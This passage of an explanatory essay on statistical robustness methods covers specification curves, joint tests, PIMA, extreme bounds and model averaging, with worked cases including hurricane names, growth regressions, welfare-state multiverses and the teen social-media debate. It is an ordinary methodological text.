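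The evidence on résumé quality is weaker, with only one of the three p-values below 0.05. Which summary to rely on is itself an analytic choice, and reporting whichever p-value is lowest is p-hacking the joint test. A simple correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, and the lowest is 0.030. Bertrand and Mullainathan had originally reported that better résumés significantly helped applicants without Black names and did not significantly help those with them. They did not report a test of the difference between these two effects, and according to the supplement the difference was not significant in either of the specifications in their paper.

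### Why 90 out of 90 can be unremarkable

For callbacks, all 90 estimates have the same sign, yet the p-value for that is 0.125. If the estimates were independent and there were no effect, each sign would be a coin toss, and the chance that all 90 agree would be 2 × (1/2)^90, or less than one in a hundred trillion trillion. But the estimates all come from the same dataset, so if the shuffling happens to give the Black names to applicants who got slightly fewer callbacks, nearly every specification will show an effect in that direction. If all 90 specifications were the same regression, their signs would always agree.

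The grid for callbacks is not far from that extreme. The men and the women are different applicants, so in shuffled data their estimates have the same sign about half the time. When they do, the estimate for everyone will usually agree too, because it is roughly the average of the two. If the other choices made no difference at all, about half of the shuffled datasets would therefore be unanimous. The actual share was about a quarter. (The p-value is half of that because Simonsohn and colleagues count a tie with the real data as half a case.)

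Simonsohn and colleagues count agreement in either direction because they didn't want to assume in advance which sign chance would favor. They call the sign that most estimates in a dataset share its *dominant sign*. The hurricane result is similar to the callback result. Although 98.6% of the estimates are positive, about 16% of the shuffled datasets agreed at least that strongly on one sign or the other.

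For callbacks this summary could never have given a significant result. No curve can do better than 90 out of 90, and even that gives a p-value of 0.125, however much employers discriminate. The published version has a different third statistic, Stouffer's *Z*, which combines all the p-values. The analyst converts the p-value of each specification into a *z*-score, with a sign for the direction of the effect, and calculates

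*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √*k*.

For independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist, *Z* lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The specifications of one study are not independent, so the analyst compares *Z* with its values in the resampled data. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a tutorial for the specr software package, has an example with 24 specifications in which 95% of the *Z* values without an effect fall between −7.57 and 6.86. Judging such a curve by the usual limit of 1.96 would produce many false positives. Chance alone also quite often makes several of the 24 specifications significant at once, and the 95% range for the number of significant specifications goes up to ten.

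### What a significant curve establishes

The null hypothesis is that there is no effect in any specification. Rejecting it supports the claim that there is an effect in at least one, but doesn't show which or how many. A high p-value doesn't prove that there is no effect, since the data may be too weak to reveal it. Rohrer and colleagues also note that this null hypothesis may not be sensible or may not match what readers take the result to mean. A reader who sees a significant curve is likely to draw the much stronger conclusion that the effect is robust.

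Specr's developers hesitated for a long time before adding a joint test, and did so only because users kept asking for one. They share Del Giudice and Gangestad's worry about grids full of inferior specifications, because the p-value would then mostly reflect those specifications. An early version of the test function also refitted each specification on too many rows of data, which made the p-values too small, and the developers now ask anyone who used it to redo the analysis.

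The joint test also doesn't show whether anyone selected a result. It treats the reported specification like all the others, so the p-value would be 0.85 no matter which of the 1,728 specifications Jung and colleagues had published. And if Bertrand and Mullainathan had tried all 90 specifications and reported the most dramatic result, their study would still pass.

The evidence about selection in the hurricane study comes from Jung and colleagues themselves, who wrote in their supplement that they decided to leave out Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416) after running the regressions with both storms included. They explained that the model fitted poorly otherwise, because the number of deaths varied too much. Adjusting for outliers is one of 35 ways of dealing with that problem described in a textbook by Hilbe, one of Jung's co-authors. So the data influenced the analysis, as in Gelman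 and Loken's garden of forking paths, but that doesn't mean they dropped the storms to get the result they wanted. They disclosed the decision, and since both storms have women's names, it removed the two deadliest examples in favour of their hypothesis.

### When nobody assigned the names

Shuffling works for experiments because the names were assigned at random, which is not how most data arise. Suppose the factory's analyst wants to know whether overtime causes incidents, and overtime is highest in winter. Shuffling the overtime figures would break their link with the season as well as their link with incidents, so the shuffled data would differ from the real data in more than the absence of an overtime effect.

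For such data Simonsohn and colleagues use a *bootstrap*, which draws new datasets at random from the rows of the old one. Before drawing them, the analyst removes the estimated effect. If one specification finds that each hour of overtime goes with 2 more incidents, the analyst subtracts 2 incidents for every hour of overtime from the recorded figures. Running the same specification on the adjusted figures then gives an effect of exactly zero. In symbols, specification *k* with estimate *b*ₖ gets the new outcome

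*y*ₖ* = *y*ₖ − *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

Each specification needs its own adjusted outcome, because each has its own estimate. The analyst then draws as many rows as the dataset has, with replacement, so some rows repeat and others are left out. All the specifications are refitted on the same drawn rows, which keeps their results correlated as in the real data. The analyst repeats the draw and refit hundreds of times and compares the real curve with the resampled ones. *Tone in politics is not systematically related to macro trends* follows this procedure with 500 resamples, and its p-value is the share of resamples with at least as many significant effects as the real data.

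The subtraction gives exactly zero only if the model is linear in the outcome. It fails, for example, for logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, and specr does not allow the test there. The bootstrap also cannot show that an association is causal. If inexperienced workers work more overtime and also have more accidents, every specification that ignores experience will contain the same error, and the joint test may well reject the hypothesis of no effect.

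### Choosing a specification after seeing them all

Even when the curve as a whole is significant, some of its individual specifications may be significant by chance, so picking out the significant ones brings back the original problem of cherry-picking. Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, offer a method for selecting specifications that avoids this problem. They also criticise the specification curve test for lacking a formal account of its statistical properties and for not extending to models beyond linear regression.

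PIMA starts from the contribution that each observation makes to the estimated effect. In a linear regression this is proportional to

(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)(*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ),

where *x̂*ᵢ and *ŷ*ᵢ are the values one would predict from the control variables alone. For a hurricane, the contribution is positive if the name is more feminine than predicted and the death toll is higher than predicted, or if both are lower. If femininity has an effect, most of the large contributions will have the same sign and add up to a large total. If it has none, positive and negative contributions should roughly cancel out. The analyst therefore flips the signs of the contributions at random, many times over, and checks whether the real total is larger than nearly all the totals after flipping.

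The analyst extends this to a whole grid by flipping the same observations in every specification, which preserves the correlation between specifications. PIMA then gives three results: a p-value for the hypothesis that there is no effect anywhere, as in the specification curve test; a p-value for each specification, adjusted for the size of the grid; and a lower bound on the share of specifications with an effect. With the lower bound, a researcher can say, for instance, that at least 60% of specifications have an effect, without being able to say which ones.

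The adjusted p-values are the most useful for a reader who suspects cherry-picking. The simplest adjustment would be to divide the threshold of 0.05 by the number of specifications, which for the hurricane grid gives a threshold of 0.00003. That is needlessly strict when the specifications are closely related, and PIMA can be less strict because it uses their actual correlations. A researcher can then look at every result and report whichever specification they like best, as a p-hacker does, because the adjusted p-values take that search into account.

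But a true positive in PIMA only means that the coefficient in that specification really differs from zero. It can differ from zero because the specification omits a common cause, as with overtime and inexperience. In that case, PIMA correctly detects an association that does not help answer the research question.

The original method also assumes that the observations are independent, which they often are not. In the résumé experiment, for example, a single employer usually judged four applications. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) extends the method to grouped data, such as repeated measurements of the same people. The analyst summarises each group separately and then flips the signs of the groups' contributions instead of those of single observations. The analyst therefore doesn't have to specify how the observations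 within a group depend on each other, which is another choice researchers disagree about and can get wrong.

All of this depends on which specifications are in the grid. Girardi and colleagues require every specification to be reasonable and the list to be fixed before the analysis is run. Someone who tries 1,728 specifications and declares only the 50 most favourable gets adjusted p-values that are too low. Rohrer and colleagues also imagine researchers leaving out a whole multiverse analysis when it doesn't support their conclusion. Simonsohn and colleagues answer such worries by arguing that selecting a whole family of analyses unnoticed is harder than selecting one. That is probably true, but critics can choose specifications as freely as the researchers they criticise. The hurricane grid, for example, dates from 2015, after four published letters had already shown ways to make the effect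 disappear.

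## Cross-country regressions: from Leamer's bounds to billions of models

Economists ran large grids of regressions long before specification curves existed, mostly to find out why some countries grow faster than others. There are few countries and many possible explanations, and researchers cannot randomly assign religions or investment rates to countries the way Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés. An analyst who favours one explanation can therefore often find a set of controls, a period and a group of countries that support it.

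Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that economists fit many models, "perhaps thousands", and report the one or several they find pleasing. He granted that they often mean well, but said this search invalidates the statistical theory they rely on. He called an inference fragile if minor changes in assumptions can reverse it, and he wanted researchers to report which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

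### Extreme bounds

In Leamer's remedy, a person first divides the control variables into important and doubtful ones. The important ones stay in every regression, and the doubtful ones can be included or left out. *Extreme bounds analysis* then finds the lowest and highest estimates that these rules allow.

Leamer's example compares murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression with all the variables suggests that each execution prevents 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. He then imagines five readers with different beliefs. A "right winger", who considers only the punishment variables important, gets estimates of 0.9 to 22.6 murders prevented per execution. A "rational maximizer", who also insists on the economic variables, gets 10.2 to 15.9. A "bleeding heart", who insists on the economic variables but doubts the punishment variables, gets anything from 25.6 murders prevented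 to 12.4 caused. For the other two readers, the estimate can also have either sign.

The analyst also chooses which variables count as doubtful, and the verdict depends heavily on that choice. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, a reply to Leamer, argued that this makes extreme bounds analysis arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting.

In 1992 Levine and Renelt applied a version of the method to economic growth. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, describes how they tested a single variable, such as inflation:

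1. Put four variables in every regression: a country's income at the start of the period, its investment rate, its secondary school enrolment and its population growth.
2. Add the variable being tested, and up to three others that earlier studies had linked to growth.
3. Repeat this for every combination of the others. Regression *j* gives an estimate *β*ⱼ with a standard error *σ*ⱼ.
4. Find the lowest value of *β*ⱼ − 2*σ*ⱼ and the highest value of *β*ⱼ + 2*σ*ⱼ. If the first is negative and the second is positive, the variable is not robust.

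Very few variables, if any, passed the test, and some readers concluded that nothing could be learned from the research on growth. Sala-i-Martin thought it more likely that the test was flawed.

### How one weak regression overturns twenty good ones

Suppose a variable does raise growth, and 20 regressions all estimate its effect at 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5. The extreme bounds are 1.0 and 3.0, so the variable passes. Now add a regression with a control that is almost a copy of the variable. Their effects are hard to separate, so this regression gives an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 1.0. The lower bound falls to −0.5, and the variable fails.

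The extra regression is imprecise, but it doesn't contradict the others, because 2.0 is well within its margin of error. Still, adding regressions can only widen the extreme bounds, so almost any result will fail if the grid is large enough. Under this rule, one insignificant regression is enough to reject a result, so a critic can cherry-pick just as a p-hacker can.

In Sala-i-Martin's regressions, countries that were poorer in 1960 tended to grow faster afterwards, once the regressions controlled for other differences between them. Initial income was significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions, yet it counted as non-robust under extreme bounds analysis.

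### Sala-i-Martin's alternative

Sala-i-Martin proposed giving each variable a score based on all its estimates instead of the two extremes. He collected 63 variables that might explain growth between 1960 and 1992. He set the investment rate aside at first and kept three others in every regression: income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment, all in 1960. That left 59 variables to test. He combined each of them with every possible trio of the other 58, which makes 30,856 regressions per variable and about 1.8 million in all. The version published in the *American Economic Review* has the title "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions". (He had considered combining all the variables in larger groups, but calculated that his computer, at 2,000 regressions a minute, would need about four years.)

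For each regression *j*, he calculated the probability *F*ⱼ that the coefficient lies on a given side of zero, treating its sampling error as normally distributed. The score is the weighted average

*F* = *w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*F*ₘ,

where the weights add up to 1 and are larger for regressions that fit the data better. He did this for the side of zero with the higher score, and counted a variable as strongly related to growth if its score was above 0.95.

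By this rule 21 of the 59 variables passed, including the rule of law, equipment investment and the number of years a country's economy had been open to trade. Only one passed the extreme bounds test. Part of the difference comes from a lenient threshold. Because the score uses whichever side of zero is larger, 0.95 corresponds to a p-value of 0.10 in a single regression. The usual 0.05 corresponds to a score of 0.975, which 17 variables reached.

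The weights also matter a great deal for some variables:

| Variable | Regressions in which it is significant | Extreme bounds | Weighted score | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Confucians | 100% | Pass | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Equipment investment | 99.97% | Fail | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size of the financial sector | 69.32% | Fail | 0.735 | 0.962 |
| War | 17.09% | Fail | 0.984 | 0.870 |
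| Revolutions and coups | 2.81% | Fail | 0.995 | 0.696 |

The only variable to pass every test is an unlikely cause of growth. The share of Confucians is zero in most countries, and Sala-i-Martin says it works much like a label for the fast-growing economies of East Asia. Revolutions and coups have almost as high a score, even though they are significant in fewer than 3% of the regressions. He explains that one regression, or a small set of them, fits so much better than the others that it gets nearly all the weight. Without the weights, six of the 21 variables fall below 0.95 and one new variable, the size of the financial sector, rises above it. (The paper's text counts only four, but its table shows six.)

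### Why averaging lets bad regressions count

Either average can go wrong with the factory's overtime figures. Suppose every 100 hours of overtime cause one extra incident. Inexperienced workers do more overtime and have more accidents anyway, so a regression that ignores experience gives an estimate of 3. A regression that controls for experience gives the right answer, 1. A third regression controls for both experience and visits to the first-aid room, and its estimate is close to 0. Incidents send people to the first-aid room, so once the regression controls for visits, overtime predicts almost no additional incidents.

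One of the three regressions gives the right answer, but averaging them does not. Their equally weighted average is 1.3, which is too high because it includes the regression that omits experience. Weighting them by fit gives an average close to 0, because first-aid visits predict incidents better than anything else.

Sala-i-Martin knew that a variable that is partly a result of growth can make a regression fit well for the wrong reason, so he used variables measured around 1960, before the growth took place, where he could. He also reported the unweighted scores for readers who distrusted the weights.

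The tests also disagree in some cases because they estimate different effects. Levine and Renelt controlled for investment in every regression, so their estimates show whether a variable affects growth in some way other than through investment. Sala-i-Martin first left investment out, then ran the regressions again with it included. In the second set, wars and revolutions were no longer strongly related to growth, perhaps because they harm growth mainly by discouraging investment. If so, their effect on growth is still real, but a reader who saw only the label "not robust" could easily think it wasn't.

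Economists tried to solve the problem in several ways. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller refined the weighting in 2004 and found 18 of 67 variables to be robustly related to growth, according to the University of Cambridge's *Bayesian Model Averaging* page. Hendry and Krolzig (2004), in *We Ran One Regression*, replied that one regression is enough if the analyst starts with all the variables and lets a program remove those that aren't needed, which took them less than 15 minutes. Angrist and Pischke thought the solution was better research designs. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, they thought Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about how to solve it.

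### Instability and uncertainty

In 2017 two sociologists, Young and Holsteen, proposed a broader method called multimodel analysis. It varies the controls, as extreme bounds analysis does, but also the definitions of the variables, the form of the regression and the way of calculating standard errors. It then combines the two reasons why an estimate might be wrong into one number. *Stress contagion in school*, a 2026 study of Swedish pupils that ran 9,240 models, gives the formula:

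robustness ratio = average estimate / √(*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₘ²).

Here *σ*ₛ is the average standard error, which measures how much the estimates might change in another sample, and *σ*ₘ is the standard deviation of the estimates across models. Young and Holsteen suggest treating a result as robust if the ratio is above 2. The ratio fixes the problem with the 21 growth regressions above, because the imprecise one now has little effect. For these regressions, the average estimate is 1.98 and the ratio is 3.7.

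Leamer had also divided uncertainty into a part that shrinks as the sample grows and a part that doesn't, which he called misspecification uncertainty. In his example, a room full of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers halves the standard error, but eventually the rulers are too imprecise and the researcher needs a micrometer. He argued that the data contain no information about the size of misspecification uncertainty. Young and Holsteen estimate something like it from the disagreement between models.

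Slez objected that this disagreement measures instability, or how much estimates change from one model to the next, rather than researchers' uncertainty about which model to believe. In the overtime example the estimates are 3, 1 and 0, so the robustness ratio cannot get much above 1 even with unlimited data. But anyone who knows how experience and first-aid visits are related to incidents can rule out two of the three models and be confident that the answer is 1.

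The ratio can also be high when the answer is wrong. If the factory kept no records of experience, every model would have to leave it out, and they might all give an estimate of 3, which is three times too large.

### 396 million regressions about the welfare state

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, applied the same idea on a far larger scale. They studied four outcomes: the generosity of welfare states, democratization around the world, the provision of public goods in Chinese regions, and Europeans' trust in institutions. For the welfare state they used data on 33 countries and 18 variables that earlier research had linked to generosity, and they varied six choices:

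| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variables | Every combination of the 18 | 262,143 |
| Countries | Samples based on the type of welfare state | 7 |
| Period | 1980–2000, 2000–2016 or 1980–2016 | 3 |
| Measure of generosity | Three indicators, each as a level or a change | 6 |
| Fixed effects | Combinations of country and year effects | 4 |
| Standard errors | Three ways of calculating them | 3 |

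The Social Policy Association's *Taking stock of welfare state determinants* describes the six measures. Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives 396,360,216 regressions. Each one gives an estimate for every variable it contains, for a total of 3.57 billion.

Most of the 18 variables were significant in 20% to 40% of their estimates, using a lenient threshold of 0.10. Almost all of them had many significant estimates in both directions. An analyst could therefore have reported statistically significant support for the claim that a given variable makes welfare states more generous, or for the claim that it makes them less generous. This doesn't show that anyone chose a result that way.

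The results for democratization and Chinese public goods were similar, but those for trust in institutions were more stable. People's education, satisfaction with the government and feelings about their household income predicted trust in the expected direction in most models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas attribute this stability partly to the larger sample, since the trust data come from surveys of individuals. The trust results also show that running millions of regressions doesn't make every result look fragile.

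To see which choices mattered most, they picked a regression at random, changed one choice, and checked whether the result switched between significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant. They did this 50,000 times for each variable. Changing the countries or the period switched the result far more often than changing the controls did. They also trained a neural network to predict the result from the choices, and its predictions depended mostly on the sample and the measure of the outcome. The controls mattered least in all four cases.

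If these four cases are typical, the usual table of robustness checks could fail to reveal cherry-picking because, like extreme bounds analysis, it mostly varies the controls. An author could show that a result survives ten sets of controls while every column keeps the choice that produced it, such as the start year or the group of countries.

However, the comparison between choices is not entirely fair. Replacing one group of countries with another changes most of the data and may change the number of observations, while adding a control leaves the data unchanged. A result can therefore lose its significance just because the new group is smaller.

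### Auspurg's objection

Katrin Auspurg, a sociologist in Munich, published a critical reanalysis in the same journal a few months later. According to Rohrer and colleagues, she argued that many of the models are no longer justified once one decides exactly what to estimate, and that those models produced much of the variation. In her view, the original analysis therefore mixed uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the question. She and Josef Brüderl had already made the same criticism of a study in which 29 teams analysed red cards in soccer.

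Her letter examined the effect of trade unions on social spending, where the choice of model can change the question. Without country fixed effects, a regression can compare countries with each other, so it tests whether those with stronger unions spend more. With fixed effects, each country has its own baseline, so the regression tests whether a country spends more in years when its unions are stronger. The two results can differ without either being wrong, as with the factory's two baselines. Using the change in spending instead of its level changes the question again.

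The choice of controls can also change which effect a regression estimates. If strong unions help left-wing parties into government, and those parties raise spending, then controlling for the party in government removes part of the effect of unions. A grid with every combination of 18 variables will contain many regressions like this.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas had tried to deal with bad models. They dropped regressions in which the variable of interest was closely correlated with a control. Separately, they kept only the best-fitting 10%, and they also weighted the estimates by fit. The results barely changed. But none of these statistical filters checks whether two models are estimating the same thing. The regression with first-aid visits would easily pass a filter based on fit. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from her institute, lists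 selecting models by fit and mechanically combining the options among the practices she criticises.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that researchers don't agree on which models are justified. Country fixed effects, which Auspurg favours, can increase bias as well as reduce it. Leaving out a control because unions might affect it risks leaving out a common cause. Even a well-known theory about unions and the welfare state leaves open whether to test it on all the rich countries, the European Union or only Western Europe. They worry that narrowing the grid first would assume away the disagreements the analysis is supposed to reveal.

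They also pointed out that more than 65% of the estimates were not significant even in Auspurg's own, much smaller set of models, and concluded that unions do not have a robust positive association with spending. The large share of insignificant estimates is a good reason not to call the effect established, but it is weaker evidence that the result is unstable. As with the hurricanes, most estimates can be insignificant because there are too few data, even if they are all about the same size. To show that the justified models disagree, one would have to compare their estimates and margins of error, not just count the significant results.

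Auspurg is right that the billions of estimates exaggerate how uncertain researchers should be about any one question. But her alternative requires good reasons for choosing a model, and researchers often don't give any. Auspurg and Brüderl's 2019 slides, *Theory-Guided Research*, cite a finding that only 25% of the papers in one sociology journal justified their choice of controls. If an author never says what the estimate is supposed to measure, critics can't tell which alternatives are fair, and the author can reject any inconvenient one as an answer to a different question.

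Results look much more stable when researchers choose the checks for a particular claim. Brodeur et al. (2026) reanalysed published papers in economics and political science, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same sign. The median effect was 99% of its original size. The 72% isn't directly comparable with the 20% to 40% for welfare states, because most published results had already been found significant, and a reanalysis usually stays fairly close to the original.

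Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a measure of how far such checks depart from the original question. The method treats each check as a deliberately biased version of the main regression and estimates the distance between the two estimands, allowing for sampling error and for the correlation between regressions. Prallon calls the result a *robustness radius*. Its reference point is the author's main specification, so it is most useful to readers who already accept that specification as the right one.

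## Teenagers and digital technology: opposing conclusions from two specification curves

Two teams of researchers studied teenagers' use of digital technology with specification curves. They used the same three surveys but chose different sets of regressions, and they reached opposite conclusions. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University reported that teenagers who use more digital technology have slightly lower well-being, but that the association is probably too small to justify changing policy. In 2022 Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues reported that the association is several times larger for girls who use social media, and large enough to matter.

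### 604 million specifications from three choices

Orben gives a full account of the 2019 analysis in a chapter of her thesis, *Improving Transparency*. The surveys cover 355,358 teenagers:

| Survey | Teenagers | Specifications | Median association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US, 2007–2015) | 74,814 | 372 | −0.035 |
| Monitoring the Future (US, 2008–2016) | 268,672 | 40,966 | −0.005 |
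| Millennium Cohort Study (UK, children born in 2000–2001) | 11,872 | 603,979,752 (20,004 run) | −0.032 |

The associations are standardised regression coefficients. A value of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use is one standard deviation above average tend to score 0.035 standard deviations below average on well-being. In the median specification, technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being in the British survey and 0.1% or less in the American ones. The joint test rejected the hypothesis of no association in all three surveys, so the two sides agree that an association exists but disagree about its size.

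The British grid is huge because of one choice, how to measure well-being. The teenagers answered 24 questions about their well-being, and their parents or other main carers answered 25. An analyst can average any set of questions from either list, which makes (2^24 − 1) + (2^25 − 1) = 50,331,646 possible measures. There are also six measures of technology use (five questions and their average), and the analyst can include a fixed set of controls or none. Orben and Przybylski used 1,667 of the well-being measures, most of them random combinations of questions, which gave 1,667 × 6 × 2 = 20,004 specifications. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much each choice matters, calls it odd that these three grids vary only three or four choices. None of them, for example, includes separate analyses for girls and boys.

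Orben included so many combinations because she wanted her curve to cover the analyses of earlier researchers, such as Twenge in 2017, who had mixed questions from different questionnaires as they pleased. In the other chapters of her thesis, Orben used only established questionnaires. Like the grid for the fertility study, her curve is better suited to what Rohrer and colleagues call critique than to a conclusion about policy.

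### Potatoes and binge drinking

To show how small the association was, Orben and Przybylski compared it with others in the same surveys. They searched the literature for things expected to go with better well-being, worse well-being, or neither, and ran a specification curve for each. In the first American survey, eating potatoes had a negative association with well-being that was 0.86 times as strong as that of technology use, a comparison that made headlines. The association for being bullied was 4.3 times as strong as the one for technology use. In the British survey, the association for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as strong.

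Comparisons can be cherry-picked too. In the British survey, binge drinking was 1.02 times as strongly associated with low well-being as technology use was, and marijuana 1.14 times. A writer could therefore truthfully say that technology use is about as strongly linked to low well-being as eating potatoes is, or as binge drinking is. Orben and Przybylski reported both comparisons. But all these ratios use the average of every technology question in a survey, including questions about television.

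### The second curve

Twenge and her colleagues first reproduced the original results with the original grid, then made four changes. They analysed each kind of technology use separately, analysed girls and boys separately, left out controls that might be consequences of technology use, and gave the well-being scales equal weight so that one scale with many subscales couldn't dominate. For girls' social media use, the median associations were then between −0.11 and −0.24. An association of −0.20 corresponds to about 4% of the variation in well-being, ten times the 0.4% in the original paper. The association with social media use was stronger than those with binge drinking and hard drug use.

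Haidt discusses the disagreement in After Babel's *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* (2023). He and Twenge had earlier counted six choices by Orben and Przybylski, "each one defensible", that together made the association look smaller. Orben's own results show how far some of these choices move the estimate in the British survey:

| Choice | Orben and Przybylski | Twenge and colleagues | Medians in Orben's results |
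|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of technology use | All kinds in one curve | Each kind separately | All −0.032, social media −0.056, games +0.013 |
| Well-being | Combinations of questions, from teenagers or parents | Scales weighted equally | Teenagers' answers −0.046, parents' answers about 0 |
| Controls | All or none | No possible consequences of technology use | None −0.068, all −0.005 |
| Subgroup | Girls and boys together | Separately | Not reported |

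Adding the controls makes the most difference, removing more than nine-tenths of the association. The controls include family income and the mother's education, which nobody disputes, but also the teenager's closeness to their parents and attitude to school. Haidt says these psychological controls heavily suppressed the association in the second analysis. Part of the drop may instead come from a change in the sample, because a regression leaves out anyone who skipped one of its questions. Adding the controls reduces the median sample from 11,018 teenagers to 6,566, and Orben warns that those who skip questions may differ from the rest.

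No single change in the table accounts for the difference between −0.032 and −0.20, but together they might. Looking only at social media multiplies the median by 1.75, using only teenagers' answers multiplies it by 1.4, and dropping the controls multiplies it by 2.1. If these effects multiplied together, the result would be about −0.17, even without separating girls from boys. This estimate is rough, since the choices may interact and Twenge and her colleagues kept some of the controls. But it suggests that the subgroup may have received more attention than its share of the difference warrants.

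### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain options

Both sides can call their choices defensible because the word covers different situations. Del Giudice and Gangestad sort analytic choices into three types:

- *Type E (equivalent):* there are good reasons to expect the options to measure the same effect about equally well. These belong in one multiverse.
- *Type N (non-equivalent):* there are good reasons to think that some options are worse than others, or that they estimate different effects. These do not belong in one multiverse.
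- *Type U (uncertain):* nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, or they probably aren't but nobody knows which is better. The analyst should explore these separately.

They use simulated data on 300 people to show how combining specifications mechanically can hide a real effect. In the data, inflammation raises depression with a true effect of 0.20. An analyst who mechanically combines 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of controls and 4 rules for outliers gets 1,216 specifications. The median estimate is 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates are significant.

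Del Giudice and Gangestad then go through the choices one at a time. The rules for excluding outliers keep between 283 and 289 people, so that choice is type E. The measures of inflammation are type N, since an average of several blood markers is more accurate than any one marker. Whether to control for fatigue is type U. If inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, controlling for it distorts the estimate. If fatigue is instead one of the ways inflammation causes depression, an analyst who wants only the direct effect should control for it. They can't tell from the data which account is right, because both predict the same pattern of correlations. So they make two multiverses of six specifications each. The estimates are all significant and between 0.14 and 0.16 without controlling for fatigue, and all close to zero when it is controlled for.

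Closeness to parents plays the same part in the argument about teenagers. A girl who spends her evenings on her phone may drift away from her parents and become unhappy as a result, in which case controlling for closeness hides some of the harm. Or she may be on her phone because she already gets on badly with them, in which case leaving closeness out makes the phone look responsible for unhappiness that comes from the family. A survey that asks about everything at once can't distinguish these two accounts. Orben and Przybylski put regressions with and without the controls on one curve, and Twenge and her colleagues adopted one of the accounts. By Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule, both teams should have shown two curves.

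The choice between television and social media is type N if the question is about social media. The choice between teenagers' and parents' answers looks like type U. Parents may miss much of what their children feel. But Orben points out that when teenagers report both their screen time and their mood, something about the teenager may affect both reports and create an association between them.

Del Giudice and Gangestad also criticise the combinations of questions. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that is signal and not noise. If one question has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar questions has reliability

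*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The parents' 25-question scale has a reliability of about 0.80, which implies a reliability of 0.14 for a single question and 0.39 for four. Noise in the outcome shrinks a standardised association in proportion to the square root of reliability, so a single question would show only about 40% of the association that the full scale shows. The critics say that more than 15,000 measures of one to four questions went into the multiverse. That is about the number of ways to choose up to four questions out of 25, but Orben and Przybylski used only 1,667 measures in total. If each combination was equally likely to be drawn, most had around 12 questions, and the formula then gives a loss of only about a tenth. The critics are right that short measures weaken the association, but this can't explain much of the gap between −0.03 and −0.20.

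### How pooling buries a subgroup

Combining groups and then reporting the median of many estimates can hide an effect confined to one group. Suppose social media had an association of −0.20 with well-being among girls and none among boys. A regression on both sexes together would give roughly −0.10. The analyst then places this estimate on a curve with estimates for television, games and owning a computer, most of them near zero, and reports the median. The median would hardly move if the association for girls were twice as strong, because it depends on the middle of the curve.

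The clearest case is Monitoring the Future, whose questionnaires contain eleven questions about technology, including texting, gaming and video calls. Different teenagers answered different parts of the survey, and those who answered seven of these questions answered only one well-being question. As a result, all but 16 of the 40,966 specifications use one of five measures: social media, weekday television, weekend television, reading news online, or the average of these. The median for social media was −0.031, while the medians for television and news were between −0.002 and +0.008. The overall median of −0.005 therefore mostly reflects television and news.

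### The objection to the median

Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, argue that the median of a specification curve can be wrong even when there is only one kind of technology and one outcome. In their simplest simulation, a treatment has no effect, but it is correlated with a control that does affect the outcome. Of the two specifications, the one that includes the control gives the correct estimate, 0, and the one that omits it gives about 1. The median is therefore about 0.5, and the joint test was significant for a treatment effect in all 100 simulated datasets. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the specification without the control remains biased and keeps half the weight.

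Their alternative is *Bayesian model averaging*, which gives more weight to the models that the data support. They approximate the weight of model *s* by

*w*ₛ = exp(−EBICₛ/2) / Σ exp(−EBIC/2),

where the sum runs over all the models. The EBIC, or extended Bayesian information criterion, is lower for models that fit better and higher for models with more variables. In the simulation nearly all the weight goes to the model with the control, and the estimate is close to zero. They average only over the sets of controls and the subgroups, and report each pairing of a technology with an outcome separately.

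The results are *odds ratios*, which compare the odds of a problem among the heaviest users with the odds among teenagers who don't use the technology at all:

| Heaviest use | Outcome | Reported by | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic devices, 5 or more hours (US) | Thinking about suicide | Teenagers | 1.88 (1.76–2.00) |
| Social media, 7 or more hours (UK) | Depressive symptoms | Teenagers | 2.72 (1.92–3.85) |
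| Social media, 7 or more hours (UK) | Low self-esteem | Teenagers | 1.52 (1.00–2.75) |
| Social media, 7 or more hours (UK) | High total difficulties | Parents | 0.49 (0.38–0.62) |

Heavy users of social media are worse off according to teenagers' answers but better off according to their parents'. Averaging the two sets of answers gives a result near zero, which matches neither. In the American data, heavy television viewing was not associated with higher odds of suicidal thoughts, so averaging it with device use also pulls the result toward zero.

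These figures sound much more alarming than −0.03, partly because the units differ. An odds ratio of 2.72 compares seven hours a day with none, while a standardised coefficient describes a difference of one standard deviation. Semken and Rossell stress that they found associations, not causes, since sadness may lead teenagers to use more technology.

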